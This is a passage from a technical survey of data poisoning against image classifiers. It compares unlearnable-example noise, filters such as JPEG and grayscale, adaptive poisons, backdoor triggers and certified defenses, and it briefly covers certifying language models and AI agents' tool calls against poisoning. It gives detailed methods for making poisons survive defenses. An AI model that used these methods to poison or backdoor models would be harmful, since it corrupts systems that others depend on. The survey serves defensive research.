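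ARMOR does not simulate adversarial training, but Gong and colleagues tested it against two fast versions of that training, in 12 settings across four data sets. Robust error-minimizing noise protected the data better than ARMOR in nine of the settings. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, accuracy was 31.5% with robust noise and 34.4% with ARMOR, compared with 91.2% on clean data. ARMOR's result is surprisingly good for noise designed only for augmentation. However, the test did not include ordinary error-minimizing noise, so ARMOR may have done well simply because the fast training methods are weak defenses against poisoning.

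## Transformations the poisoner did not foresee

Robust error-minimizing noise is designed to withstand crops, flips and adversarial training, but the trainer doesn't have to use any of these. The altered images are public and fixed before training begins, so the trainer can try any transformation on them, including one that nobody used when the owner posted them.

### Who moves last

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter portraits so that a model trained on them won't recognize the same person in later photographs. They argued that because the user alters a picture only once, before posting it, the alteration has to mislead every model that anyone later trains on that picture. A trainer with access to the tool can run it on other photographs and train a model that recognizes people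 despite the alterations. A trainer who knows nothing about the tool can keep the pictures and wait for better recognition models. Later improvements to the tool won't protect pictures that a company has already collected.

Let $v(\delta, A)$ be the accuracy on clean test images when the poisoner publishes noise $\delta$ and the trainer uses transformation $A$. The trainer wants this number to be high and the poisoner wants it to be low. Then

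$$\max_A \min_\delta v(\delta, A) \;\le\; \min_\delta \max_A v(\delta, A)$$

On the left side of the inequality, the trainer commits to a transformation and the poisoner then picks the best noise against it. On the right side, the poisoner publishes first and the trainer then picks the best transformation. The inequality always holds, so the trainer never does worse by choosing second.

The difference can be large in practice. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of noise and transformation. Four of their results compare two kinds of noise, a coarse random block pattern whose distribution depends on the class and the class-targeted error-maximizing poison.

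| Published data | Trainer converts to grayscale | Trainer applies JPEG at quality 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Block noise | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| Error-maximizing poison | 19.4% | 84.0% |
| Clean data | 88.8% | 87.7% |

A trainer who commits to converting images to grayscale gets 19.4% accuracy once the poisoner adapts to that choice, and one who commits to JPEG compression gets 40.2%. If the poisoner has to publish first, the trainer gets at least 82.8%.

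To benefit from moving last, the trainer must be able to tell which transformation worked. For unlearnable data, a small set of clean, labeled images is enough, though each candidate requires its own training run. The poisoning is also easy to detect, because the model does very well on the training images and badly on clean ones. But a targeted poison or a hidden-trigger backdoor leaves accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, and the trainer doesn't know the target or the trigger, so the trainer can't tell which transformation worked.

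The poisoner has the advantage when the training recipe is fixed and known in advance. Gradient matching overcame crops and flips because nearly every trainer uses them, so poisoners could plan for them. A company that runs new data through the same published training script every month gives poisoners the same advantage.

### Grayscale and JPEG against robust noise

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) proposed countering unlearnable examples with simple compression, mainly grayscale conversion and JPEG. Neither requires the trainer to know how the poisoner made the noise.

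Grayscale conversion replaces a pixel's three color values with one weighted average, typically 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the noise adds 8 to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green, the average changes by only about −1.4, so most of the noise disappears while the shapes in the picture remain.

JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from a constant brightness to fine stripes. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, which is larger for finer patterns and for lower quality settings. If the noise adds 6 to the strength of a pattern that is otherwise absent and the step size is 20, rounding returns the strength to zero. Strong patterns in the picture survive with a small error.

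Liu, Chen and Zhang tested both methods on robust error-minimizing noise. They again trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with the noise bounded at 8/255.

| Trainer's transformation | Robust noise | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 23.2% | 91.5% |
| Mixup | 24.9% | 93.9% |
| Random reordering of color channels | 64.4% | 92.0% |
| Grayscale | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 67.2% | 91.0% |
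| JPEG, quality 50 | 82.9% | 87.9% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 84.6% | 87.1% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 82.8% | 83.9% |

Even light compression, at quality 90, raised accuracy from 23% to 67%. At quality 20, accuracy was within 2.5 points of that for clean data compressed the same way, and within seven points of that for uncompressed clean data. Adversarial training with a radius of 4/255 reached only 42.8% on the same kind of noise and requires far more computation.

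Designing the noise to survive adversarial training may even have made it easier to remove in other ways. At quality 50, ordinary error-minimizing noise still held accuracy to 55.1%, compared with 82.9% for robust noise. Grayscale reversed the order, and training on images with ordinary noise reached 89.2%, as high as training on clean data. Since each kind of noise holds up better against a different filter, a trainer who can test both has an advantage.

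The JPEG result does not carry over to larger images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, repeated the tests on CIFAR-10 and on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, JPEG raised accuracy on robust noise from 25.8% to 81.0%, much as Liu, Chen and Zhang had found. On ImageNet, JPEG raised it only from 20.9% to 24.2%, while grayscale raised it to 41.6%, so a trainer who relied on the CIFAR-10 results would have picked the less effective filter. They give no result for clean ImageNet data, but Fu and colleagues reached 80.7% on the same classes with a different training schedule. It is unclear why JPEG did so little on ImageNet.

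Strong compression comes close to a single defense that works whichever noise the poisoner used, at least on CIFAR-10. At quality 10, Liu, Chen and Zhang measured at least 74% accuracy against each of the eight kinds of noise they tested. But training on clean data gave only 83.9% at that setting, so a trainer who compresses everything as a precaution loses more than seven points of accuracy if the data contains no poison.

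### Augmentations that look for a high loss

A trainer can also use the model's loss to find which transformations disrupt the noise. Unlearnable data produce a low training loss because the model predicts the label from the noise, so the loss rises if a transformation damages the noise. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023) use this in *Learning the Unlearnable*. Their method, UEraser, combines three operations: random smooth changes across the image, a random choice from a standard list of augmentations, and a reordering of the color channels. Early in training, it creates several versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which is the MaxUp rule applied to stronger transformations.

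In the tests by Wang and colleagues, UEraser raised accuracy on robust error-minimizing noise from 25.8% to 43.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.9% to 51.6% on the ImageNet subset. The CIFAR-10 figure may understate what UEraser can do, because it reached much higher accuracy on other poisons in a later test with longer training. For that test, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, trained for 200 passes over the data, while Wang and colleagues trained for 80. On autoregressive noise, which follows a simple rule from one pixel to the next, UEraser reached 45.8% in the shorter test and 89.4% in the longer one, where it reached 91.9% on clean data. Dang and colleagues did not test robust error-minimizing noise.

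Their own method replaces UEraser's short list with up to 18 operations and searches it by gradient. The trainer first trains a surrogate on the poisoned data until it relies on the noise, then freezes it. Next, the program learns an augmentation policy $T_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_w(T_\theta(x)),\, y\big) - \lambda_1 \|\phi(T_\theta(x)) - \phi(x)\|_2^2 - \lambda_2 \|T_\theta(x) - x\|_2^2$$

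where $f_w$ is the surrogate and $\phi$ gives the features of a separate network trained on ImageNet. The first term rewards transformations that break the surrogate's predictions. The other two keep the image recognizable, since a transformation that erased the picture would also raise the loss. During the search, the program blends the outputs of all candidate operations with adjustable weights, so that it can pass gradients back to the weights. Poisoners use differentiable augmentation in much the same way, but this trainer already has the finished poison.

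The table gives clean test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the "random" column, the program draws operations at random instead of learning which to use.

| Training data | Learned policy | Random | UEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.6% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 80.0% | 77.3% | 83.9% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 80.0% | 77.3% | 88.4% |
| Self-ensemble protection | 78.1% | 70.8% | 89.7% |
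| DeepConfuse | 70.3% | 90.4% | 89.7% |
| Neural tangent attack | 55.0% | 80.3% | 90.2% |
| Autoregressive noise | 22.1% | 48.0% | 89.4% |

UEraser, the older method, did better than the learned policy on all six poisons. The gain over random choice on error-minimizing noise is also small, and it disappeared on ResNet-50, where the two methods reached 83.1% and 83.2%. (The learned and random columns have identical entries for error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise, which may be a copying error.)

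The comparison puts the learned policy at a disadvantage, however, because the program learned it on error-minimizing noise and applied it unchanged to the other five poisons. When Dang and colleagues learned a new policy for the neural tangent attack, accuracy rose from 55.0% to 85.9%. The new search also included grayscale, so the gain does not come entirely from adapting to that attack's noise. The result still suggests that a trainer using this method should run the search on their own training data.

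Dang and colleagues also argue that their search would withstand an adaptive poisoner. If the noise survived grayscale, for example, grayscale would no longer raise the surrogate's loss, and the search would shift its weight to other operations. This is the order-of-moves argument again, and it works only if some remaining operation destroys the noise without ruining the picture. They leave testing the search against such a poisoner to future work.

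### New noise that withstands the filters

Three papers from 2026 propose noise that is harder to filter out. Two rely on the form of the pattern, and the third optimizes the noise through random filters.

Liu, Chen and Zhang use a linear classifier as the surrogate, which scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values. They train it on the clean images and then choose a perturbation $\delta$ for each image by minimizing

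$$\lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(\delta),\, y\big) + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(f_{\text{lin}}(x - \delta),\, \text{uniform}\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.9$. The first term makes the perturbation alone predict the label. The second makes the altered image, $x - \delta$, look equally like every class to the linear classifier, which hides the picture's own evidence. A deep network trained on these images picks up the simple linear connection between noise and label and learns little else. The noise for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds to create, compared with 15 hours for robust error-minimizing noise on the same measurements.

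The method does not simulate any transformations, yet accuracy stayed at 17.0% under grayscale and 11.1% under mixup. JPEG compression was more effective against the poison, raising accuracy to 35.3% at quality 90, 50.9% at quality 50 and 76.7% at quality 10. Adversarial training with a radius of only 2/255 raised accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 29.0% for robust noise.

Liu, Chen and Zhang suggest that noise a linear model can separate by class is more robust in general, but their results for block noise are evidence against this. Block noise is linearly separable, yet converting images to grayscale raised accuracy to 82.8% and reordering the color channels raised it to 73.0%. Linear separability may help, but the noise also has to survive changes in color.

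In their main tests, the trainer uses augmentations, JPEG compression and adversarial training without knowing how the data was poisoned. A trainer who did know would have an obvious countermeasure to try: orthogonal projection, an existing defense that fits a linear classifier to the poisoned data and removes the directions the classifier uses from every image. Wang and colleagues found that this raised accuracy on block noise from 22.7% to 89.7%. The newer linear noise may be harder to remove because it differs from image to image.

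Wang and colleagues themselves combine two patterns. The first is ordinary noise within 8/255 that pushes each image toward a fixed wrong class, computed on five saved versions of a surrogate. The second shifts the red, green and blue values of the whole image by three constants that depend on the class. JPEG removes fine detail but keeps the average color of a block, so the shift mostly survives. Grayscale weakens the color shift but leaves much of the fine noise. Removing one pattern at a time shows how they complement each other:

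| Noise | No filter | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine noise only, one surrogate | 28.6% | 18.7% | 80.7% |
| Color shift only, one surrogate | 32.4% | 70.9% | 47.3% |
| Both, five saved surrogates | 12.5% | 11.9% | 31.2% |

This protection again comes from the form of the noise, because the optimization does not pass through JPEG or grayscale. The noise also held UEraser to 19.6% on CIFAR-10, but on the ImageNet subset UEraser reached 49.2%, close to the 51.6% it reached on robust error-minimizing noise. Another defense cleans the training images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) and reached 57.5% on CIFAR-10.

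The comparison with older noise is uneven because the color shift is in addition to the 8/255. Three measures of image similarity, rather than a fixed bound, limit the shift. One, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, adds no penalty above 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 25/255 per pixel. The other two may be stricter. The size of the changes can greatly affect the results. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested an older method that blurs images differently for each class and changes pixels by about 22/255 on average. With crops and flips, accuracy was 24.7% at full strength and 87.5% after they clipped the changes to 8/255.

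Of the three papers, Wang and colleagues' has the clearest tests of a trainer who knows the method. They first let the trainer add random color shifts and pixel noise to the altered images. Accuracy stayed below 30% on four architectures. Replacing the pixel noise with adversarial training helped the trainer somewhat more. But random color shifts are a weak response to a constant shift because they average to zero over many draws, so images of one class still differ in average color from images of another.

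A better-informed trainer would subtract each channel's average from every image. If $c$ is the constant shift in a channel, then

$$(x + \delta + c) - \text{mean}(x + \delta + c) = (x + \delta) - \text{mean}(x + \delta)$$

and the shift disappears exactly, except where pixel values had already reached 0 or 255. JPEG can then deal with the fine noise. Wang and colleagues tested this combination too, and accuracy rose to 68.0% on a ResNet-18 and 65.8% on a VGG-19. They cite these results as evidence of robustness because six older kinds of noise allowed about 80% under the same treatment. For a data owner, though, a rise from 13% to 68% means that most of the protection is gone, and the trainer needed only two routine preprocessing steps.

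Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, prepare for filters by simulating them. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. At each training step, the program removes a random band of frequencies from the altered image and adjusts the noise so that the surrogate's loss stays low on what remains:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_M \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(M \odot \mathcal{F}(x + \delta))),\, y\big)\Big]$$

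Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $M$ is a random mask of zeros and ones. This term is expectation over transformation (EOT) with frequency filters in place of crops. A second term spreads the noise over many frequencies, and a third makes the surrogate's predictions from low and high frequencies agree. A small network generates the noise, which follows a similar pattern within each class.

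The random masks provide most of the poison's resistance to filtering. When the trainer removed high frequencies, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.1% with the full method and 57.4% when Cai and colleagues left out the random masking. Without a filter, the two versions gave 9.4% and 11.1%, so a test without filtering would have shown little of the masks' benefit.

When JPEG compression was combined with a filter that removes high frequencies, accuracy was 11.0% at quality 90, 25.4% at quality 50 and 54.6% at quality 10, where clean data gave 82.2%. Although its designers did not simulate JPEG, the noise survives mild compression, probably because JPEG also acts mainly on frequencies. Heavy compression recovers much of the accuracy.

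Their result for adversarial training deserves more caution. They report 10.8% accuracy with the altered data and 85.0% with clean data. The clean figure is close to the 84.8% that Fu and colleagues measured at a radius of 8/255, which is also the bound on this noise. If their training also used that radius, a low adversarial loss on the altered images would guarantee a low loss on the originals. But a model with 10.8% accuracy has almost certainly not learned the originals. Either the adversarial loss stayed high, which the trainer would notice, or the trainer's search failed to find the worst perturbations. In the second case, a more thorough search could recover more accuracy.

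Cai and colleagues tested several existing defenses against unlearnable examples, and the most effective raised accuracy to 25.1%. None of these defenses was designed for their noise, and they leave adaptive defenses to future work. Because the noise is similar within a class, a trainer who knows the method could look for the shared pattern.

### Starting from a pretrained model

All of these methods assume that the trainer starts from random parameters. A network that has already learned to recognize objects from other photographs is less likely to rely on the noise. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from networks trained on ImageNet and trained all their layers on altered CIFAR-10 data.

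| Architecture | Clean data | Robust error-minimizing noise | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 74.5% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 85.1% | 14.8% |
| VGG-11 | 88.4% | 63.3% | 22.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 87.2% | 61.1% | 20.3% |

Robust noise lowered the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-50 by only 1.4 points. It did more damage on VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, so pretraining doesn't protect every network equally. The clean accuracies are also lower than the 91% or more that the same ResNet-18 architecture usually reaches when trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10, so in this setup, pretraining as a precaution would again have reduced accuracy.

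To check whether the earlier training was responsible, Li and colleagues replaced the layers of a pretrained ResNet-18 with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy on the altered data fell steadily as they replaced more layers. They also found that training on error-minimizing noise changed the pretrained network's parameters about as much as training on clean data did, so the network apparently kept learning from the pictures. In a network trained from scratch, the same noise left the parameters closer to their starting values.

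BAIT, the last column of the table, is their reply. The poisoner uses a pretrained surrogate and one noise pattern per class. In simulated training steps, the surrogate learns to label images correctly while they carry their own class's pattern. The poisoner then puts the pattern of class $j$ on an image of class $i$ and adjusts it so that the surrogate answers $j$:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i + \delta^j),\, y^j\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i + \delta^i),\, y^i\big)$$

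If the cat pattern makes the surrogate classify even a picture of a truck as a cat, the pattern must outweigh what the network has already learned about trucks. The program starts with wrong classes that the surrogate easily confuses with the right one and ends with the least similar ones. BAIT was less effective on CIFAR-100, where a pretrained ResNet-50 still reached 28.0% accuracy, compared with 60.7% on clean data.

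BAIT shows that a poisoner can prepare for pretraining when the starting network resembles the surrogate, but a much stronger starting network is harder to mislead. Cai and colleagues tested their full-spectrum noise on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and retrained only its last image layers. Before any training on CIFAR-10, CLIP classified 79.2% of its test images correctly. After training on the altered images, it reached 86.2%, compared with 90.5% for clean images. Cai and colleagues emphasize that older noise lowered accuracy by less than one point, but training on their altered images still improved CLIP by seven points. This result fits the warning from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues that a trainer only has to wait for better models.

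### Training against simulated poisons

A trainer who fears a targeted poison can't try several filters and keep the one that works, because no measurement on clean images reveals the attack. Like the poisoner, the trainer has to prepare in advance. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues do this by simulating poisons during training, a defense that stopped gradient matching in all 20 runs.

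This gives the trainer back part of the advantage of moving last. The real poisoner optimizes against a surrogate and cannot revise the images afterwards, whereas the trainer computes new simulated poisons at every step, aimed at the weaknesses of the model's current parameters. The trainer doesn't need to know the real target, because the simulated targets change from step to step and the model has to become less sensitive to this type of manipulation in general.

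The poisoner in the adaptive test knew the defense and its settings, so the result does not depend on keeping them secret. A trainer who relies on JPEG is in a weaker position, because a poisoner could use BPDA to include JPEG in the optimization. The defense does require the trainer to guess the type of attack correctly. Simulated gradient matching prepares the model for a few images meant to change one prediction, and the trainer can simulate backdoors in the same way. But if every image in the data set carries error-minimizing noise, the model has no clean images from which to learn the correct answer.

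## What certified defenses guarantee

A certified defense covers attacks up to a stated size, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Its proof allows for the worst data that a perfectly informed poisoner could supply, so it holds no matter what the poisoner anticipates. Further tests of the defense that simulates poisons during training, by contrast, would still cover only gradient matching.

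### A proof about every data set within reach

Let $g(S, x)$ be the label that a test image $x$ receives after training on a data set $S$. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call a prediction robust if

$$g(S', x) = g(S, x) \quad \text{for every } S' \in \mathcal{B}(S)$$

where $\mathcal{B}(S)$ contains every data set that the poisoner could make from $S$ within the stated limits. (In their full definition, the attacker may also alter the test image.) The limits can apply to the number of altered images, the size of each change, or both. An experiment tries a few members of $\mathcal{B}(S)$, while a certificate covers them all.

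The trainer usually has only the poisoned data, but the guarantee still applies if the limit on changes also covers undoing them. If an attacker made nine changes to the clean set, reversing those nine changes would restore it. So if the trainer certifies a label against any nine changes to the poisoned set, the clean set would have produced the same label.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sound methods from complete ones. A sound method never certifies a prediction that an attack within the limits could change, and a complete method certifies every prediction that is safe. The paper uses "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete, so when such a method fails to certify an image, a successful attack may or may not exist. A model can therefore withstand more poisoning than its certificate shows, but less than a test with a weak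 attack indicates.

### Differential privacy and its group bound

Differential privacy is a way to limit what anyone can learn about a single record from the result of a computation. If one record hardly affects the result, one poisoned image can't do much harm either. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon_{DP}, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in U] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_{DP}} \Pr[M(D') \in U] + \delta$$

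for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes $U$. For a targeted attack, $U$ could be all the models that label a certain otter as a Labrador. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare outcomes that break the main limit. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD, the gradient noise from the comparison with mixup and CutMix.

A poisoner who alters $l$ images moves the data set $l$ steps away. Applying the definition once per step gives

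$$\Pr[M(D) \in U] \;\le\; e^{l \varepsilon_{DP}} \Pr[M(D') \in U] + \delta \, \frac{e^{l\varepsilon_{DP}} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon_{DP}} - 1}$$

For the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 1%, $l = 500$. If $\delta = 0$ and no outcome may become more than twice as likely, the trainer needs

$$e^{500\,\varepsilon_{DP}} \le 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \varepsilon_{DP} \le \frac{\ln 2}{500} \approx 0.0014$$

If 1% of training runs on clean data produced a model that mislabels the otter, a poisoner with 500 images could not raise that share above 2%. With a positive $\delta$, the second term of the bound would raise this limit by about $720\delta$.

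At $\varepsilon_{DP} = 1$, one altered image can make an outcome at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely. For 500 images the factor is $e^{500}$, a number with 218 digits, so the bound rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

A trainer who trains many models and uses their most frequent answer can accept a somewhat larger $\varepsilon_{DP}$. If 90% of the models label an image correctly, the share of wrong answers could grow almost fivefold from 10% and stay below half. An $\varepsilon_{DP}$ below $\ln 5 / 500 \approx 0.0032$ would protect that answer from 500 poisons.

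### DP-InstaHide

Borgnia and colleagues wanted to obtain such a guarantee from augmentation. They started from InstaHide, a scheme that mixes images and then multiplies them by random masks to hide the originals. Its privacy claims had no sound proof, and other researchers soon broke it. DP-InstaHide replaces the masks with added noise:

$$z = \frac{1}{k}(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_k) + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $\sigma$. The trainer sees only images like $z$, so a privacy guarantee for these images also covers any model trained on them.

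A $k$-way mixture averages $k$ original images, so replacing one of them changes the result only $1/k$ as much as it would change an unmixed image, and the same noise hides the change better. For a single released image, $\varepsilon_{DP}$ is at most $1/(k\sigma)$, compared with $1/\sigma$ for noise alone. Borgnia and colleagues conclude that $k$-way mixup makes the guarantee at least $k$ times stronger.

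Mixup without noise gives no guarantee. A mixture that contains a particular image can have pixel values that no mixture of the other images has. Adding that image to the data can therefore raise an outcome's probability from zero to a positive value, an increase that no finite factor can bound. In the formula, $\varepsilon_{DP}$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero.

The factor of $k$ applies to one mixed image, but training needs many. For $T$ mixtures drawn from $n$ originals, the theorem gives

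$$\varepsilon_{DP} = T \log\left(1 - \frac{k}{n} + \frac{k}{n}\, e^{1/(k\sigma)}\right)$$

Borgnia and colleagues evaluate it for $T = n = 50{,}000$, the size of CIFAR-10, and for noise scales up to 32/255. At that largest scale, the formula works out as follows:

| Images in each mixture | $\varepsilon_{DP}$ for the whole data set |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,800 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 16 | 10 |
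| Limit for very wide mixtures | 8 |
| Needed for 500 poisons and a factor of 2 | 0.0014 |

Mixing lowers $\varepsilon_{DP}$ a great deal at first, but never below about $1/\sigma$, which is 8 here. Wider mixtures make each original image fainter but include it more often, as mixup does with a poison. At $\varepsilon_{DP} = 8$, a single altered image could make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely. The noise levels in the experiments therefore give no useful guarantee against even one poison, let alone 500.

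Reaching 0.0014 would require a noise scale of about 720, in units where the largest distance between any two images is 1. The theorem assumes this maximum, and it measures distance by adding up the differences over all pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of 16/255 on each adds up to a distance of 193. For ordinary images, the true $\varepsilon_{DP}$ is therefore much higher than the table suggests. It also grows in proportion to $T$, so a trainer who draws new mixtures in each of 40 passes multiplies it by 40.

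Borgnia and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from the noise as small, and show it only in plots. They also report that the theoretical $\varepsilon_{DP}$ predicts the success of gradient matching surprisingly well across mixture widths and noise levels, which makes it useful for choosing settings. They acknowledge that private training usually protects better in practice than the theory guarantees, probably because real attacks seldom achieve the worst case.

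### Partition and vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) obtain a certificate without noise. The trainer splits the training data into separate partitions, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each test image. A fixed rule assigns each training image to a partition. For photographs, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of partitions. The assignment depends only on the image, so adding or removing one training image changes only one partition and at most one vote on each test image.

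Suppose that 30 of 50 models label a picture as a cat, 12 as a dog and 8 as something else. Each vote that moves from cat to dog narrows the gap of 18 by two. After nine such moves the vote is tied at 21, and the tie-breaking rule decides. In general, if $n_c$ models vote for the winning class $c$, the label is safe against

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

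insertions or deletions. The term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new pixel values may send the image to a different partition. A certificate of nine thus covers four altered images.

The proof assumes that a poisoner controls the vote of any model whose partition contains even one changed training example. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the poisoner computed the perturbation, how large it is, or whether it survives crops and flips. Levine and Feizi train the CIFAR-10 models with ordinary augmentation, and optimizing the poison to survive that augmentation doesn't weaken the guarantee.

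Each model learns from only a small part of the data, however. On CIFAR-10 they found:

| Partitions | Images in each | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

The median certificate is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images still have correct, certified predictions. With 1,000 partitions, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack, so there is no median certificate.

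The defense is far from being able to certify a prediction against 500 altered images. Under the actual assignment rule, these count as 1,000 changes, so the poisoner could move 1,000 votes from the winner to the runner-up and close a gap of 2,000. The gap would have to be larger than that, and it can't exceed the number of models. The trainer would therefore need more than 2,000 partitions with fewer than 25 images each, and nearly all the models would have to agree. If an altered image always stayed in its partition, the trainer would still need more than 1,000 partitions with fewer than 50 images each. Even at 50 images per partition, fewer than a quarter of the votes are correct on average.

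The best median certificate on CIFAR-10 covers four altered images, or 0.008% of the training set. Achieving it lowers accuracy to 70%, compared with about 92% for the single networks in the poisoning experiments. Results are much better when a model can learn the task from very few examples. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 3,000 partitions of 20 images each gave 93.36% accuracy and a median certificate of 509, which covers 254 altered images, or 0.4% of the data.

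### Certificates from 2022 to 2026

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained larger certificates by training several models on each image. There may be little room left for better voting schemes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any defense. If the conjecture is true, partition and vote comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the trainer uses the learning method that needs the least data.

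Models that learn from a few examples are therefore promising. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) presents a method for adapting large pretrained models to new tasks and reports a certified accuracy of 96% with three poisoned samples on CIFAR-FS, a test of learning from a few images. Three samples can be a substantial share of such a small training set, but the result doesn't show that the method could withstand hundreds of poisons in a large one.

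Partition and vote also doesn't use the perturbation bound. It treats a barely visible change like a completely new picture, so a proof that accounted for the size of the change could certify more. Rose and Oprea provide such a proof for a method that repeatedly draws a random sample of the training images, adds noise, trains a model on the result and then takes a vote of all the models. A small sample will usually contain few poisons, and the noise partly hides them.

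For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they measure how well the noise hides $s$ poisons by

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

Here $r$ is the largest allowed length of a perturbation (the square root of its summed squares) and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value ranges from 0, when the noisy poisons can't be told from the noisy originals, to 1, when they always can. Their CIFAR-10 experiments with label changes and backdoors use $r = 0.5$. One poison of that length gives 0.52 at a noise level of 0.35, which they used in their tests of different perturbation lengths. But a perturbation of 16/255 on every color value has a length of about 3.5, which gives a value above 0.99999, so this much noise hides almost nothing of the perturbations that gradient matching uses.

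The same limit appeared in tests on MNIST, where certificates were much larger for perturbations of length 1 than for unlimited changes, but only slightly larger at length 2. Stronger noise would hide larger perturbations, but it would also make the images too hard to classify. The method needs 1,000 models for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST.

Rose and Oprea can also certify against backdoors, including small changes to the test image. On a task with only two digits, more than 45% of test images were still classified correctly and certified when the attacker could poison 2% of the data. An older method that adds noise to the whole training set could not certify any images when the attacker could poison more than 0.5%. The test limited the trigger and the training perturbations to a length of 1 each. An 8 × 8 patch that changes every color value by half its range has a length of about 7, so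 a trigger like Sleeper Agent's would usually exceed the limit.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers backdoors by combining randomized training with noise on the test image. A single pair of $\varepsilon_{DP}$ and $\delta$ only roughly describes a training procedure, so the method uses the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon_{DP}$. It also treats added and removed images separately. Both steps tighten the bounds, and the paper reports better certificates for DP-SGD than those from an earlier analysis of many altered records.

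The largest certificates cover attacks that change only labels, so they don't protect against clean-label poisons. Because the images are untouched in these attacks, the trainer can safely learn image features from the whole data set and use the partitions only for the labels. With 1,000 partitions, Levine and Feizi reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many labels a poisoner must change to alter each model's vote, instead of assuming that one is enough. For one type of model, they certified a median of 219 changed labels with 10 partitions but only 173 with 1,000. A single model without partitions still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the data.

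Voting certificates now apply to language models as well as images. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how much training data a poisoner would have to change to make a language model produce a particular harmful word or phrase. It reports certificates for an AI agent's calls to software tools when 0.5% of the data is poisoned.

### What the certificates leave out

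A certificate holds only up to its stated budget. If every image carries error-minimizing noise, every partition contains altered images, so any vote could be affected. The radius condition for adversarial training still applies, because it limits the size of each change, not the number of changed images.

The proof also guarantees that a prediction stays the same, which is useful only if a model trained on clean data would have been right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that partition and vote protects against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. If a large patch hides the dog in an image and a clean model would answer "cat" anyway, the guaranteed prediction is still "cat".

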